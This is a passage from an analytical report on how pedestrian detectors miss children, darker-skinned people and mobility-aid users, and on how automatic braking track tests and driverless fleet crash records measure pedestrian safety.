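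With a required overlap of 75%, eight detectors scored an average precision of 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. With a required overlap of 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors were therefore about equally good at finding both groups, but they placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box can give the software the wrong position for a person, but that is a less serious error than missing the person altogether.

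Labelling habits may explain part of the difference. The eight detectors were trained on images in which the box around a person generally left out umbrellas and suitcases, whereas boxes in BDD100K often include them. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the detectors on BDD100K itself, its gap at 75% overlap shrank from about 10 points to 6. They also acknowledged that, with a sample of 100 darker-skinned people, the score for any one detector could be wrong by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

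For *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled the age and gender of 589 pedestrians in INRIA, an older collection of street photographs. He then looked up how 33 detectors had performed on each pedestrian. Twenty-seven of the detectors, including all of the 24 best, missed children more often than adults. Averaged over all 33, the miss rate for children was 4 percentage points higher, or about 1.3 times the adult rate. The miss rate for women was 1 point higher than for men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

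Only 7% of the pedestrians, about 41, were children. The significance test compared detectors with one another, but all 33 were tested on the same children, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 33 independent results would be. Most of the detectors used methods that deep learning has since replaced, and one person did all the labelling.

Brandão found that the most accurate detector missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet still missed fewer children than the next-best detector. A company that picked the detector with the smallest gap between adults and children could therefore choose one that misses more children.

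### Li and colleagues' larger test

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, which a software engineering journal published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight deep-learning detectors that others had already trained, four that recognise many kinds of object and four built for pedestrians. The 8,311 images came from four datasets recorded from vehicles: CityPersons, separate day and night sets from EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K.

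Two annotators independently labelled each person's age group and gender, and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements. The annotators agreed closely on who was a child. Following common practice, they labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. This produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, of which 591 (about 3%) were for children. Wilson and colleagues had already collected the 3,513 skin-tone labels for the training images of BDD100K, so these labels cover only people who appear large in the image.

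On average, the detectors missed about 44% of the children and 24% of the adults, so a child was almost twice as likely to be missed as an adult. Li and colleagues report the gap as 20.14%, meaning percentage points. All eight detectors did worse on children, and the gap persisted when Li and colleagues removed up to four-fifths of the adults to make the groups more equal in size.

The gap between a detector's miss rates for adults and children is a poor guide on its own. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 21 points. PRNet, a pedestrian detector, missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 17 points. PRNet is fairer by this measure, but it missed more than twice as many children.

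### How the skin-tone result changed

The first version of the study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, and this figure was widely repeated. Later versions reported that detectors missed lighter-skinned people 0.44 points more often. The gaps for each detector show where the change came from. The later figures below add up the results that Li and colleagues give for three levels of image contrast, and their average matches the published 0.44.

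| Detector | Gap in first version | Gap in later version |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | +30.7 | −1.4 |
| RetinaNet | +28.0 | −3.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | −2.7 | −2.2 |
| ALFNet | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| CSP | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| MGAN | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| PRNet | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | +7.5 | −0.4 |

(A plus sign means that the detector missed darker-skinned people more often. All figures are percentage points.)

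The results changed for the four general detectors but not for the four pedestrian detectors. Two of the general detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had produced almost all of the original gap. In the first version, each missed 306 of 789 darker-skinned people (38.78%). In the later version, YOLOX missed 30 and RetinaNet missed 35. Two different detectors are unlikely to miss exactly the same number of people by chance, so a fault in how the researchers processed the results seems a likelier explanation than two separate biases, though this is an inference from the numbers. One sentence in the later version's summary still lists skin tone among the significant biases, despite the revised results.

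The finding about children hardly moved, from 19.67 points in the first version to 20.14 in the later one.

Low light widens the gap between the miss rates for children and adults. In the later version, the gap grows from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. Both figures are higher than the overall gap because the night-only dataset contains about 21% of the labelled adults but only 12% of the children. Detectors miss far more people at night, so this difference raises the overall miss rate for adults more than the one for children. But the night-only dataset has just 68 labelled children, so the increase of 3 points is much less certain than the gap itself.

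Women are also missed more often than men in the dark. The first version found almost no gap by day but a gap of 3.5 points at night, and the later version also reports that the gap widens in low light. For skin tone, the first version found that darker-skinned people were missed more often at night, by 9.68 points. This gap again came from YOLOX and RetinaNet; the other six detectors, on average, missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. In the later version, the night-time gap by skin tone is not significant.

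These gaps are small compared with the effect of darkness, which made everyone harder to detect. The four pedestrian detectors missed between 27% and 35% of adults by day and between 50% and 73% at night.

Rain also raised miss rates, by about 11 percentage points for both adults and children, so the gap between them barely changed. Li and colleagues note that three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant age bias in rain. This is probably because the sample was tiny. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 children.

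### Skin tone in photographs and children in a simulator

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested DETR, a detector that uses a transformer, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image to each other. They first used FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs made for checking computer vision for bias. DETR found lighter-skinned people more reliably, even when the researchers darkened the images.

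They then removed every photograph that showed people with different skin tones together. On the remaining images, the result reversed, and DETR did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The advantage for lighter skin also varied with real lighting. It appeared in well-lit photographs and mostly vanished in dim ones, although one might expect darkness to widen it.

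Because the result depends so much on the choice of photographs, it is weak evidence about the effect of skin tone itself. Pathiraja and colleagues therefore moved to CARLA, a driving simulator in which they could change the pedestrian and keep the street and weather the same. Skin tone and gender made little difference there. But the simulator had so few suitable figures that they could use only one pedestrian for each skin tone, and clothing covered most of the figures' skin.

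Together, the skin-tone studies do not show that detectors consistently fail to find darker-skinned people. There is better evidence for the gap Wilson and colleagues found in how accurately detectors draw boxes around people, though it comes from a small sample.

Children fared worse in the simulator, as they had in photographs. The difference in the detector's confidence disappeared when pedestrians were close to the car. This is only partly reassuring, because a car needs to detect people well before they are close.

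### Standing still, facing sideways and hidden legs

Pedestrians also differ in how they stand and how much of them the camera can see. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied these differences using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Annotators had already recorded which way each person faced, the positions of 17 points on the body, such as knees and elbows, and whether each point was visible. The researchers used these positions to determine automatically whether a person's legs were together and whether an elbow was bent. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector released in 2025.

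At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22%. The gaps were:

| Pedestrians missed more often | Compared with | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or knees bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing it | 3.0 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing away | 6.3 |
| A lower-body joint hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
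| An upper-body joint hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Part of the head hidden | The same part visible | 4.7 |

Someone crossing the road is usually side-on to an approaching car, so the detectors do worse on the people most likely to be in its path. A person whose legs are together is often standing still, perhaps at a kerb and about to cross, although a single image cannot confirm this.

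Hidden legs have by far the largest effect on detection. A low wall or a parked car can cover a person's legs but leave the head and shoulders in view, as often happens just before a pedestrian steps out between vehicles. However, a joint is rarely hidden alone, so the 21-point figure describes partly hidden people in general rather than the effect of covering one knee.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained YOLOv12-S further on pedestrian images. At the same threshold of 0.25, this reduced the gap for people with a hidden left ankle from 33 points to 21 but raised the overall miss rate from 20% to 23%. Which version protects pedestrians better depends on how many of them are partly hidden on the streets where the car will drive.

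### People who use mobility aids

Well-known driving-image datasets, including those from the robotaxi company Waymo, label pedestrians without recording who uses a wheelchair, walker or cane, so the standard labels can't be used to calculate how often a detector misses these people. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) introduces a dataset that records these mobility aids. The researchers filmed volunteers in a university car park in Montreal, using a camera on a four-metre pole, and labelled about 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on part of the footage and tested them on the rest.

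Wheelchair users were among the easiest people to detect. With a required overlap of 50%, YOLOX scored an average precision of 89 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 66 for pedestrians without an aid and 16 for cane users. The score for cane users was low partly because the detectors often labelled them as ordinary pedestrians, which the test counts as an error. A car that made this mistake would still detect a person, but it might wrongly predict that she would cross at an average walking speed.

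By contrast, Ohn-Bar (2023) reports in *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* that leading perception models fail on people with mobility aids. Training may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' detectors had learned from footage of the same car park, filmed on the same day with the same few wheelchairs, and a detector on the road has no such training. The volunteers were also graduate students who did not normally use the aids, so they may have moved differently from people who do. Liu and colleagues' study shows that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users, but not how often a detector trained on ordinary driving images would miss one.

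Other researchers have tried to fill the gap in the data. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built a simulated environment that includes pedestrians with disabilities, because real fleets may rarely record them. In *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian collected public images and sorted the people in them into children, elderly people, people with disabilities and everyone else.

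None of these experiments reports a separate miss rate for cyclists, and none compares how well software predicts the movements of children and adults once it has detected them. The second omission could matter as much as the gap in detection. Brandão points out that children often run, play or bend down to pick things up, and software that has tracked a child perfectly may still predict that she will keep walking like an adult.

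### Why detectors miss children more often

Size is the best-supported explanation. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, and Pathiraja and colleagues found no difference in confidence close to the car. A person's height in an image is roughly proportional to real height divided by distance from the camera. A child 1.1 metres tall at 25 metres looks about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 40 metres. If size were the only cause, a detector that first found adults at 40 metres would first find this child at 25. A car travelling at 14 metres per second would then need to brake at 4.7 m/s² to stop for the child and 2.7 m/s² to stop for the adult.

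Children's smaller size may not be the only reason they are harder to detect. Brandão suggests that their more varied postures also contribute, and none of these studies compared children and adults whose bounding boxes were the same size. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did a similar check for posture by repeating their analysis with only the larger figures, and every gap kept its direction and roughly its size.

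Li and colleagues left out people who were more than slightly occluded, or hidden behind something, so occlusion cannot explain much of the age gap they measured. Wilson and colleagues also removed partly hidden people from their images, and the skin-tone gap they measured at 75% overlap remained. But a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child. Tests that exclude hidden and very small figures therefore leave out some of the most dangerous situations for children, and may understate how much more often a car would miss children than adults.

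A shortage of children in the training images is a plausible cause, but these studies did not test it directly. Training aims to reduce a detector's total error, which falls only slightly when the detector improves on a group that makes up a few per cent of the examples. When Li and colleagues removed adults, they changed only the test images, so their result does not show how the training images affect detection.

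Wilson and colleagues made errors on darker-skinned people count three times as much as usual during training. The score for darker-skinned people at 75% overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3, but the score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Adding new examples, rather than giving existing ones more weight, would also show the detector more variety.

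Rarity does not fully explain every gap. About three-quarters of the people in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' images had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with a bent elbow. Bent arms may give a person a more distinctive outline.

Labelling errors could push the results either way. Random mislabelling mixes the two groups together and makes the measured gap between them too small. If annotators tend to take small, distant adults for children, the gap looks too large, because detectors miss small figures more often. Li and colleagues' annotators agreed closely, which makes random errors less likely, but two people can share the same tendency. The size of the gap is therefore not well established, but its direction is, because the higher miss rate for children appears in Brandão's photographs, in all four of Li and colleagues' datasets and in a simulator, where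 nobody has to guess who is a child.

### A 20% miss rate over ten frames

The demographic studies score single images, but a car receives a stream of them. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people in any one frame and a person is in view for ten frames, or one second at ten frames per second. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing her in all ten is:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million

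On this assumption a miss rate of 20% is harmless, but misses tend to come in runs. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a person who is small, side-on or half hidden in one usually still is in the next. The table keeps the average miss rate at 20% and changes only how the misses are grouped.

| Pattern of misses | Chance of missing a person in all ten frames |
|---|---|
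| Each frame is independent | 1 in 10 million |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 80% of the time | 1 in 37 |
| One person in five is hard to detect and missed in 90% of frames; the others are missed in 2.5% | 1 in 14 |
| The detector always misses the same people | 1 in 5 |

A test on unrelated images cannot distinguish these four detectors. The pattern of misses across frames also changes what a gap between groups means. Suppose the miss rate is 40% for children and 20% for adults. If misses are independent across frames, the chance of missing a child ten times in a row is about 1 in 9,500, roughly a thousand times the chance for an adult. If the detector always misses the same people, it misses two in five children and one in five adults. The ratio is then only two, but the danger to both groups is far greater.

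Ten missed frames do not always lead to a collision. If a car travelling at 14 metres per second is 50 metres from a pedestrian when the missed frames begin, it detects her at 36 metres and can brake gently. If they begin at 28 metres, it detects her at 14 metres and can stop in time only with full emergency braking.

Tracking software can bridge a short run of missed detections, but it also loses people. In one of Liu and colleagues' recordings, annotators marked 35 continuous tracks. The best-scoring combination of detector and tracker for that recording produced 451, because it repeatedly started new tracks for people it had already tracked.

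### Cars with more sensors

The main objection to applying these results to robotaxis is that the tested detectors use only camera images, whereas many driverless cars also have lidar and radar. Brandão says a car's sensors and its repeated views of the same pedestrian will probably make its errors different from those he measured. Some of the detectors also perform too poorly to resemble anything a careful company would use. CSP, for example, missed more than 60% of the large, clearly visible people in Li and colleagues' skin-tone test.

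Extra sensors should help most where they do not share the camera's weaknesses. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less, and the wider gaps that Li and colleagues found at night may not carry over to a car that has it. But a van that hides a child from the camera will usually also hide her from a lidar mounted nearby. Children also reflect fewer laser pulses than adults at the same distance because they are smaller. If a camera and a lidar each miss 20% of people, together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same people. The objection is therefore strongest for darkness and weakest for small or hidden pedestrians, including many children.

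None of these studies had access to the software of a working robotaxi, so they cannot show how much of the gap remains. A company could show this by publishing the distance at which its cars first detect children, adults and wheelchair users, by day and at night, with all sensors running. It would also need to publish the confidence threshold and how often its software misses the same person in consecutive frames. Without those figures, the experiments are a good reason to test robotaxis separately with children, but they don't provide an estimate of how often a robotaxi would miss one. Outsiders can still test the complete car on a track with pedestrian dummies.

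## Track tests and the people they leave out

In a track test, a complete car drives toward a dummy and testers record whether it stops. This tests the sensors, the brakes and the software that combines the sensor data, which the image experiments could not do. But most published track results come from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a human driver fails to, so they are evidence about driver assistance and only indirectly about driverless cars.

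### One run, step by step

In the United States, FMVSS 127, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking, sets out the instructions for such a test (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). Technicians first warm the brakes, clean the sensors and aim the headlamps. The track must be dry and the wind light, because a gust could make the dummy sway. For a night run, the light on the track must not exceed 0.2 lux, about as bright as a moonlit road without streetlamps. The car uses its low beams in some runs and its high beams in others.

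The dummy is the size of an adult or a child, with moving legs and surfaces that appear roughly human on camera and radar. In a crossing test, a motorised platform carries it into the lane, timed so that a car that did not brake would hit it at a chosen point on the front bumper, such as the middle or a quarter of the way in from one side.

The car approaches at a steady speed, say 40 km/h, and nobody touches the brake. With full emergency braking and the 0.3-second delay that Kaul and colleagues assume, the car must react at least 9.5 metres from the dummy to stop in time, which is 0.86 seconds before they would meet. A dummy walking at 5 km/h towards the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide enters the car's path only 0.65 seconds before they would meet. The software therefore has to react before the dummy is in front of the car.

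Under FMVSS 127, a car passes only if it does not touch the dummy. According to the *FMVSS 127 Whitepaper* from VBOX Automotive, which makes test equipment, the car must avoid contact on every run. A car that slows from 40 to 13 km/h before impact fails, even though it hits the dummy with only about a tenth of the energy it had before braking.

A manufacturer could pass by making the car brake at almost anything, so the standard also tests for needless braking. The car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked vehicles. It must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either test. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which explains the standard, calls these two tests only a baseline.

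### Night tests and reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, began rating how well cars brake for pedestrians in 2019 and later added tests at night. Its standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to AutoInformed's *High Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey (2024) varied the pedestrian's clothing. They drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to highlight the movement of a walking body. Light towers set the lighting at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux.

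| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier IIHS night rating | Advanced | Not rated | Superior |
| Trials that ended in a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Speed lost: black clothes, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Speed lost: black clothes, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Speed lost: reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(The Forester stopped completely in every trial but one.)

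The strips are meant to help human drivers recognise a person, but the Mazda didn't slow at all for a dummy wearing them, though it slowed a little for one in plain black. A pedestrian who dresses to be seen could therefore be in more danger from such a car. Street lighting helped the Mazda when the dummy wore black, but Kidd and Spivey found no consistent benefit from lighting or conspicuous clothing across the cars. They suggest the sensors may be inadequate or the software too brittle to handle changes in how people look at night.

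Three models tested at one speed cannot represent the whole market, but the Forester's results show that 2023 equipment could do the task. The Honda's results are a reason for caution about ratings, because it had earned the second-best grade at night yet did not slow at all for a dummy in black with only its low beams and no street lighting. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier IIHS research on crash records, which similarly found that pedestrian braking reduced crashes by day but not at night.

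### The American rule and its delay

Because most American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, NHTSA tested six 2023 models on a dark track before finishing the rule. The numbers that met its requirements were:

| What the dummy did | High beams | Low beams |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Stood in the car's path | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Moved along the car's path | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

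NHTSA took these results as evidence that carmakers could meet the standard. Hyundai's American technical centre objected that 0.2 lux is darker than a typical city street, where 82% of pedestrian deaths occur. Some commenters wanted the test to include streetlights, as European tests do. The agency replied that a car that could cope with the worst lighting could also cope with better lighting. That is reasonable if performance improves steadily with light, but two of the cars did worse when reflective strips made a person easier to see. A test in the dark with one set of clothes is therefore weak evidence of how a car will perform on a lit street where people wear many kinds of clothes.

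The standard also includes no tests in rain. The magazine publisher Consumer Reports told NHTSA that it already runs repeatable braking tests on wet roads, but the agency said it lacked the information to make such tests a legal requirement. It also declined lidar makers' request to test cars driving towards a low sun.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, including those of people in vehicles. Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider. It corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian but refused most of their other requests, in an amendment published under the same title as the rule (Federal Register, 2024). The industry's main trade group then sued, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

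The standard is law, but carmakers do not have to comply until September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 date stands for now.

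Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially confusing because the government is also speeding up deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too. The two sides disagree more about the deadline than about the evidence. If current cars often fail in the dark, a later deadline postpones a rule that many models would break, but it also exposes pedestrians to those cars for longer.

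NHTSA has been slow with consumer ratings too. It postponed adding pedestrian braking to its five-star scheme from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, after carmakers complained that it had not published some of the test procedures for pedestrian protection (Shepardson 2025, Reuters).

### Who the dummies stand for

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, tests for more kinds of people, though its ratings are not a legal requirement. The 2024 version of its protocol for vulnerable road users includes an adult stepping out from the near side, a cyclist riding ahead of the car and a motorcyclist whose path the car turns across. In another Euro NCAP test, a child walks out from behind parked cars. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation based on the first three tests,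 but replaces the cyclist with a slower e-scooter. Euro NCAP overhauled its ratings for 2026, so the last column of the table applies only to the 2024 version.

| Person in front of the car | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | Yes | Yes |
| Child on foot | Yes | Yes |
| Adult cyclist | No | Yes |
| Motorcyclist | No | Yes |
| E-scooter rider | No | No |
| Cargo bike rider | No | No |
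| Wheelchair user | No | No |
| Person with a cane or walker | No | No |
| Person lying or crouching | No | No |
| Person pushing a cart or pram | No | No |

The entries for FMVSS 127 follow from its equipment list, which contains an adult dummy, a child dummy, a dummy car and the steel plate. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from 4activeSystems, another equipment maker, describes the pedestrian dummies as crossing from either side or standing in the car's path, so no test has one on the ground.

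The legal duty covers more than the tests do. eCFR defines an emergency braking system as one that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users", and the car must brake for a "pedestrian", which the standard does not define. A manufacturer may well be required to make its cars brake the same way for a wheelchair user, but no test in the standard would show if they failed to.

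The people these tests leave out differ from the dummies in ways that could affect whether a sensor detects them. A wheelchair user sits low and doesn't swing her legs, and a cart can hide the lower half of the person pushing it. In the image experiments, hidden legs raised miss rates more than any other feature. Elaine Herzberg, who was walking with a bicycle when the Uber test car killed her, also matches none of the dummies. The tests don't show whether a car that stops for a standing adult will stop for all these people.

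### Drawing a set of simulated encounters

NHTSA designed its tests around the most common kinds of pedestrian crash. That is sensible when each run is expensive, but it leaves out people who are hit in rare kinds of crash. Simulated runs are cheap, so a developer can test thousands of encounters and has to decide how to choose them.

One method is to adapt the track tests, as He and colleagues do in a simulation that represents a pedestrian as a moving point with a circle half a metre in radius around it. This can show whether a car brakes early enough once it has detected a pedestrian, but not whether it would detect her. The simulation would also represent a wheelchair user in the same way.

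Another method is to rebuild real crashes. DeepAccident, a public collection of 690 simulated scenarios, draws on NHTSA's crash reports. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepAccident's crashes are between vehicles, and that the pedestrians and cyclists are background traffic. A collection based on real accidents can therefore contain many pedestrians without testing a collision with any of them.

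Developers can also search recorded or simulated traffic for dangerous moments. A common measure is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by how fast they are approaching each other. It works poorly for someone waiting at the kerb, because she is not yet on a collision course. On the DeepAccident data, Gamerdinger and colleagues found that it flagged only 3% of the pedestrians they had labelled critical. Their own measure, which allows for sudden changes of direction, flagged 45%. The labels rest on similar assumptions about where a pedestrian might go, which gives their measure an advantage. Even so, a developer who selected scenes using only time to collision could discard most of those that are dangerous for pedestrians.

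The developer still has to choose how many test encounters to give each group. If it draws 1,000 in proportion to American deaths in 2024, when 7,080 pedestrians and 123 people on mobility aids died, about 17 will involve a mobility aid. Drawing in proportion to everyday encounters adds another problem, because people who find the streets too dangerous stay at home and hardly appear in the data.

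Oversampling gives small groups more encounters than their share. Suppose the developer simulates 300 encounters with each of three groups, and the last column shows how often a car really meets them:

| Group | Failures in 300 | Failure rate | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 3 | 1% | 90% |
| Children on foot | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| People using mobility aids | 15 | 5% | 2% |

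The car fails in 3% of the simulated encounters, but this is not the failure rate to expect on the street, where the three groups are not equally common. Weighting each group's failure rate by the group's share of street encounters gives an estimated overall rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.08 × 3% + 0.02 × 5% = 1.24%. If the developer eliminated every failure involving a mobility aid, the overall rate would fall only to 1.14%.

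The weighted total helps estimate collective risk, while the separate rates show how much worse an encounter is for someone in a smaller group. Sampling encounters in proportion to how common they are gives a fair estimate of the total but very little information about people who use mobility aids. With 20 mobility-aid encounters and a true failure rate of 5%, a test has a 36% chance of recording no failures.

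### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same probability p of hitting the dummy in every run. The chance that it gets through n independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good when there are at least about 30 runs. The table uses the exact formula.

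| Runs without a collision | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 clean runs for each group, or about 475 runs if one ends in a collision. A thousand clean encounters drawn in proportion to deaths would show that the overall failure rate is no higher than 0.3%. But only 17 of those encounters would involve people using mobility aids, so the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 16%.

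The Forester failed to stop in one trial, which was 2% of its total, so it must have had between 40 and 66 trials. If it had 50, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. That estimate treats the trials as a random sample of one kind of encounter, but they covered a fixed set of clothing and lighting conditions.

Runs also have to be independent. Three hundred repeats with the same dummy, on the same track and at the same speed, show little more than that the car handles that one situation reliably. Gamerdinger and colleagues obtained 1,920 scenarios by viewing 480 of the simulated scenarios from four vehicles each, but these count as at most 480 independent events.

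When a test allows no failures, the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A car that hits the dummy in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of passing a test of five runs but only a 5% chance of passing one of 300. A failure in the longer test may come from a small variation in the track or the weather, which is one of the concerns that VBOX Automotive raises. A regulator that wants many runs would do better to set an acceptable failure rate for each group and allow the number of collisions consistent with it.

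### Building cars to pass the test

Critics of standard tests can object that manufacturers will design cars for the test dummy and neglect real people. The history of automatic emergency braking partly supports them. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their American models, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. But the promise concerned collisions with other vehicles, and a system qualified if it could slow a car from 25 to 15 mph, although most deaths occur at higher speeds.

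The same history is also a reason to add tests. IIHS credits its pedestrian rating with helping to make pedestrian detection common, and says that carmakers responded when it introduced a harder vehicle test in 2024. The institute is judging its own work, but the argument is plausible. If manufacturers build what the tests reward, wheelchair users stand to benefit from tests that include a wheelchair dummy.

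A regulator can also make the test harder to predict. FMVSS 127 gives many conditions as ranges, such as any temperature from 0 to 40 °C and any light level up to 0.2 lux, so a manufacturer cannot tune its cars to a single value. The regulator could likewise choose clothing, posture and mobility aids from a published list without announcing the selection in advance.

A regulator can keep the number of tests manageable by choosing conditions at random. Ten kinds of people, four outfits, three light levels and five speeds make 600 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 180,000 runs. Doing 300 runs for each kind of person, with the outfit, light level and speed chosen at random each time, would take only 3,000. If there were no failures, the results would put an upper limit of about 1% on each group's average failure rate. The tests could still miss a combination that always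 fails, such as one outfit in one kind of light, so the regulator should run more tests of any combination that exposes a weakness.

Driverless cars would need a different test. Emergency braking tests hold the speed constant until the car reacts, on the assumption that a human driver set it. A driverless car sets its own speed, including how fast it passes a parked van that may hide a child. Testers would need to give the car a destination, let it drive past the van and release the dummy at a moment the car cannot predict. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving systems, and expects eventually to identify skills that these systems must demonstrate in repeatable tests.

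## Crash records of driverless fleets

Track tests leave out the people whom driverless taxis meet on public streets, but over enough miles the taxis' crash records show how often those people get hurt. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with no human driver in the car. Waymo counts seven crashes over those miles that injured a pedestrian and nine that injured a cyclist. Judging those numbers requires a benchmark for human drivers, and Waymo's is several times as high as one based on a study by IIHS. For cyclists, the fleet looks clearly safer than human drivers only against Waymo's benchmark.

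### Which crashes count

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes on public roads if automated driving was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, but they are also the only national collection of driverless crashes, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Comparing raw counts with those for human drivers would be unfair to the companies, because until June 2025 they had to report any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or more than $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those.

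In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to remove this difference by reading the reports. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents once duplicates and updates were removed. They then dropped incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving, and contacts that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. This left 736 incidents. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

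This judgement matters most for bystanders. Of the 736 incidents, 39 involved contact with a pedestrian and 20 involved a cyclist. Teoh and colleagues kept only six of the pedestrian cases and five of the cyclist cases. Companies had to report any crash with a vulnerable road user, however light the contact, so many of the discarded cases may have been trivial. But Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used the same federal reports and treated any crash in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider as one a reasonable person would report. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but Jang's keeps more than six times as many pedestrian crashes.

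Waymo avoids the question by counting every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, however slight, and leaving out contacts that hurt nobody.

### Building the human benchmark

Crash rates for human drivers are calculated from police crash records and government estimates of miles driven. Both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues leave out motorways and count each vehicle in a crash separately. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Nationally, counting vehicles raises the rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. It makes little difference to the rate of pedestrian collisions, which usually involve one vehicle.

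Police records miss many injuries. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes:

benchmark = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × police-reported rate

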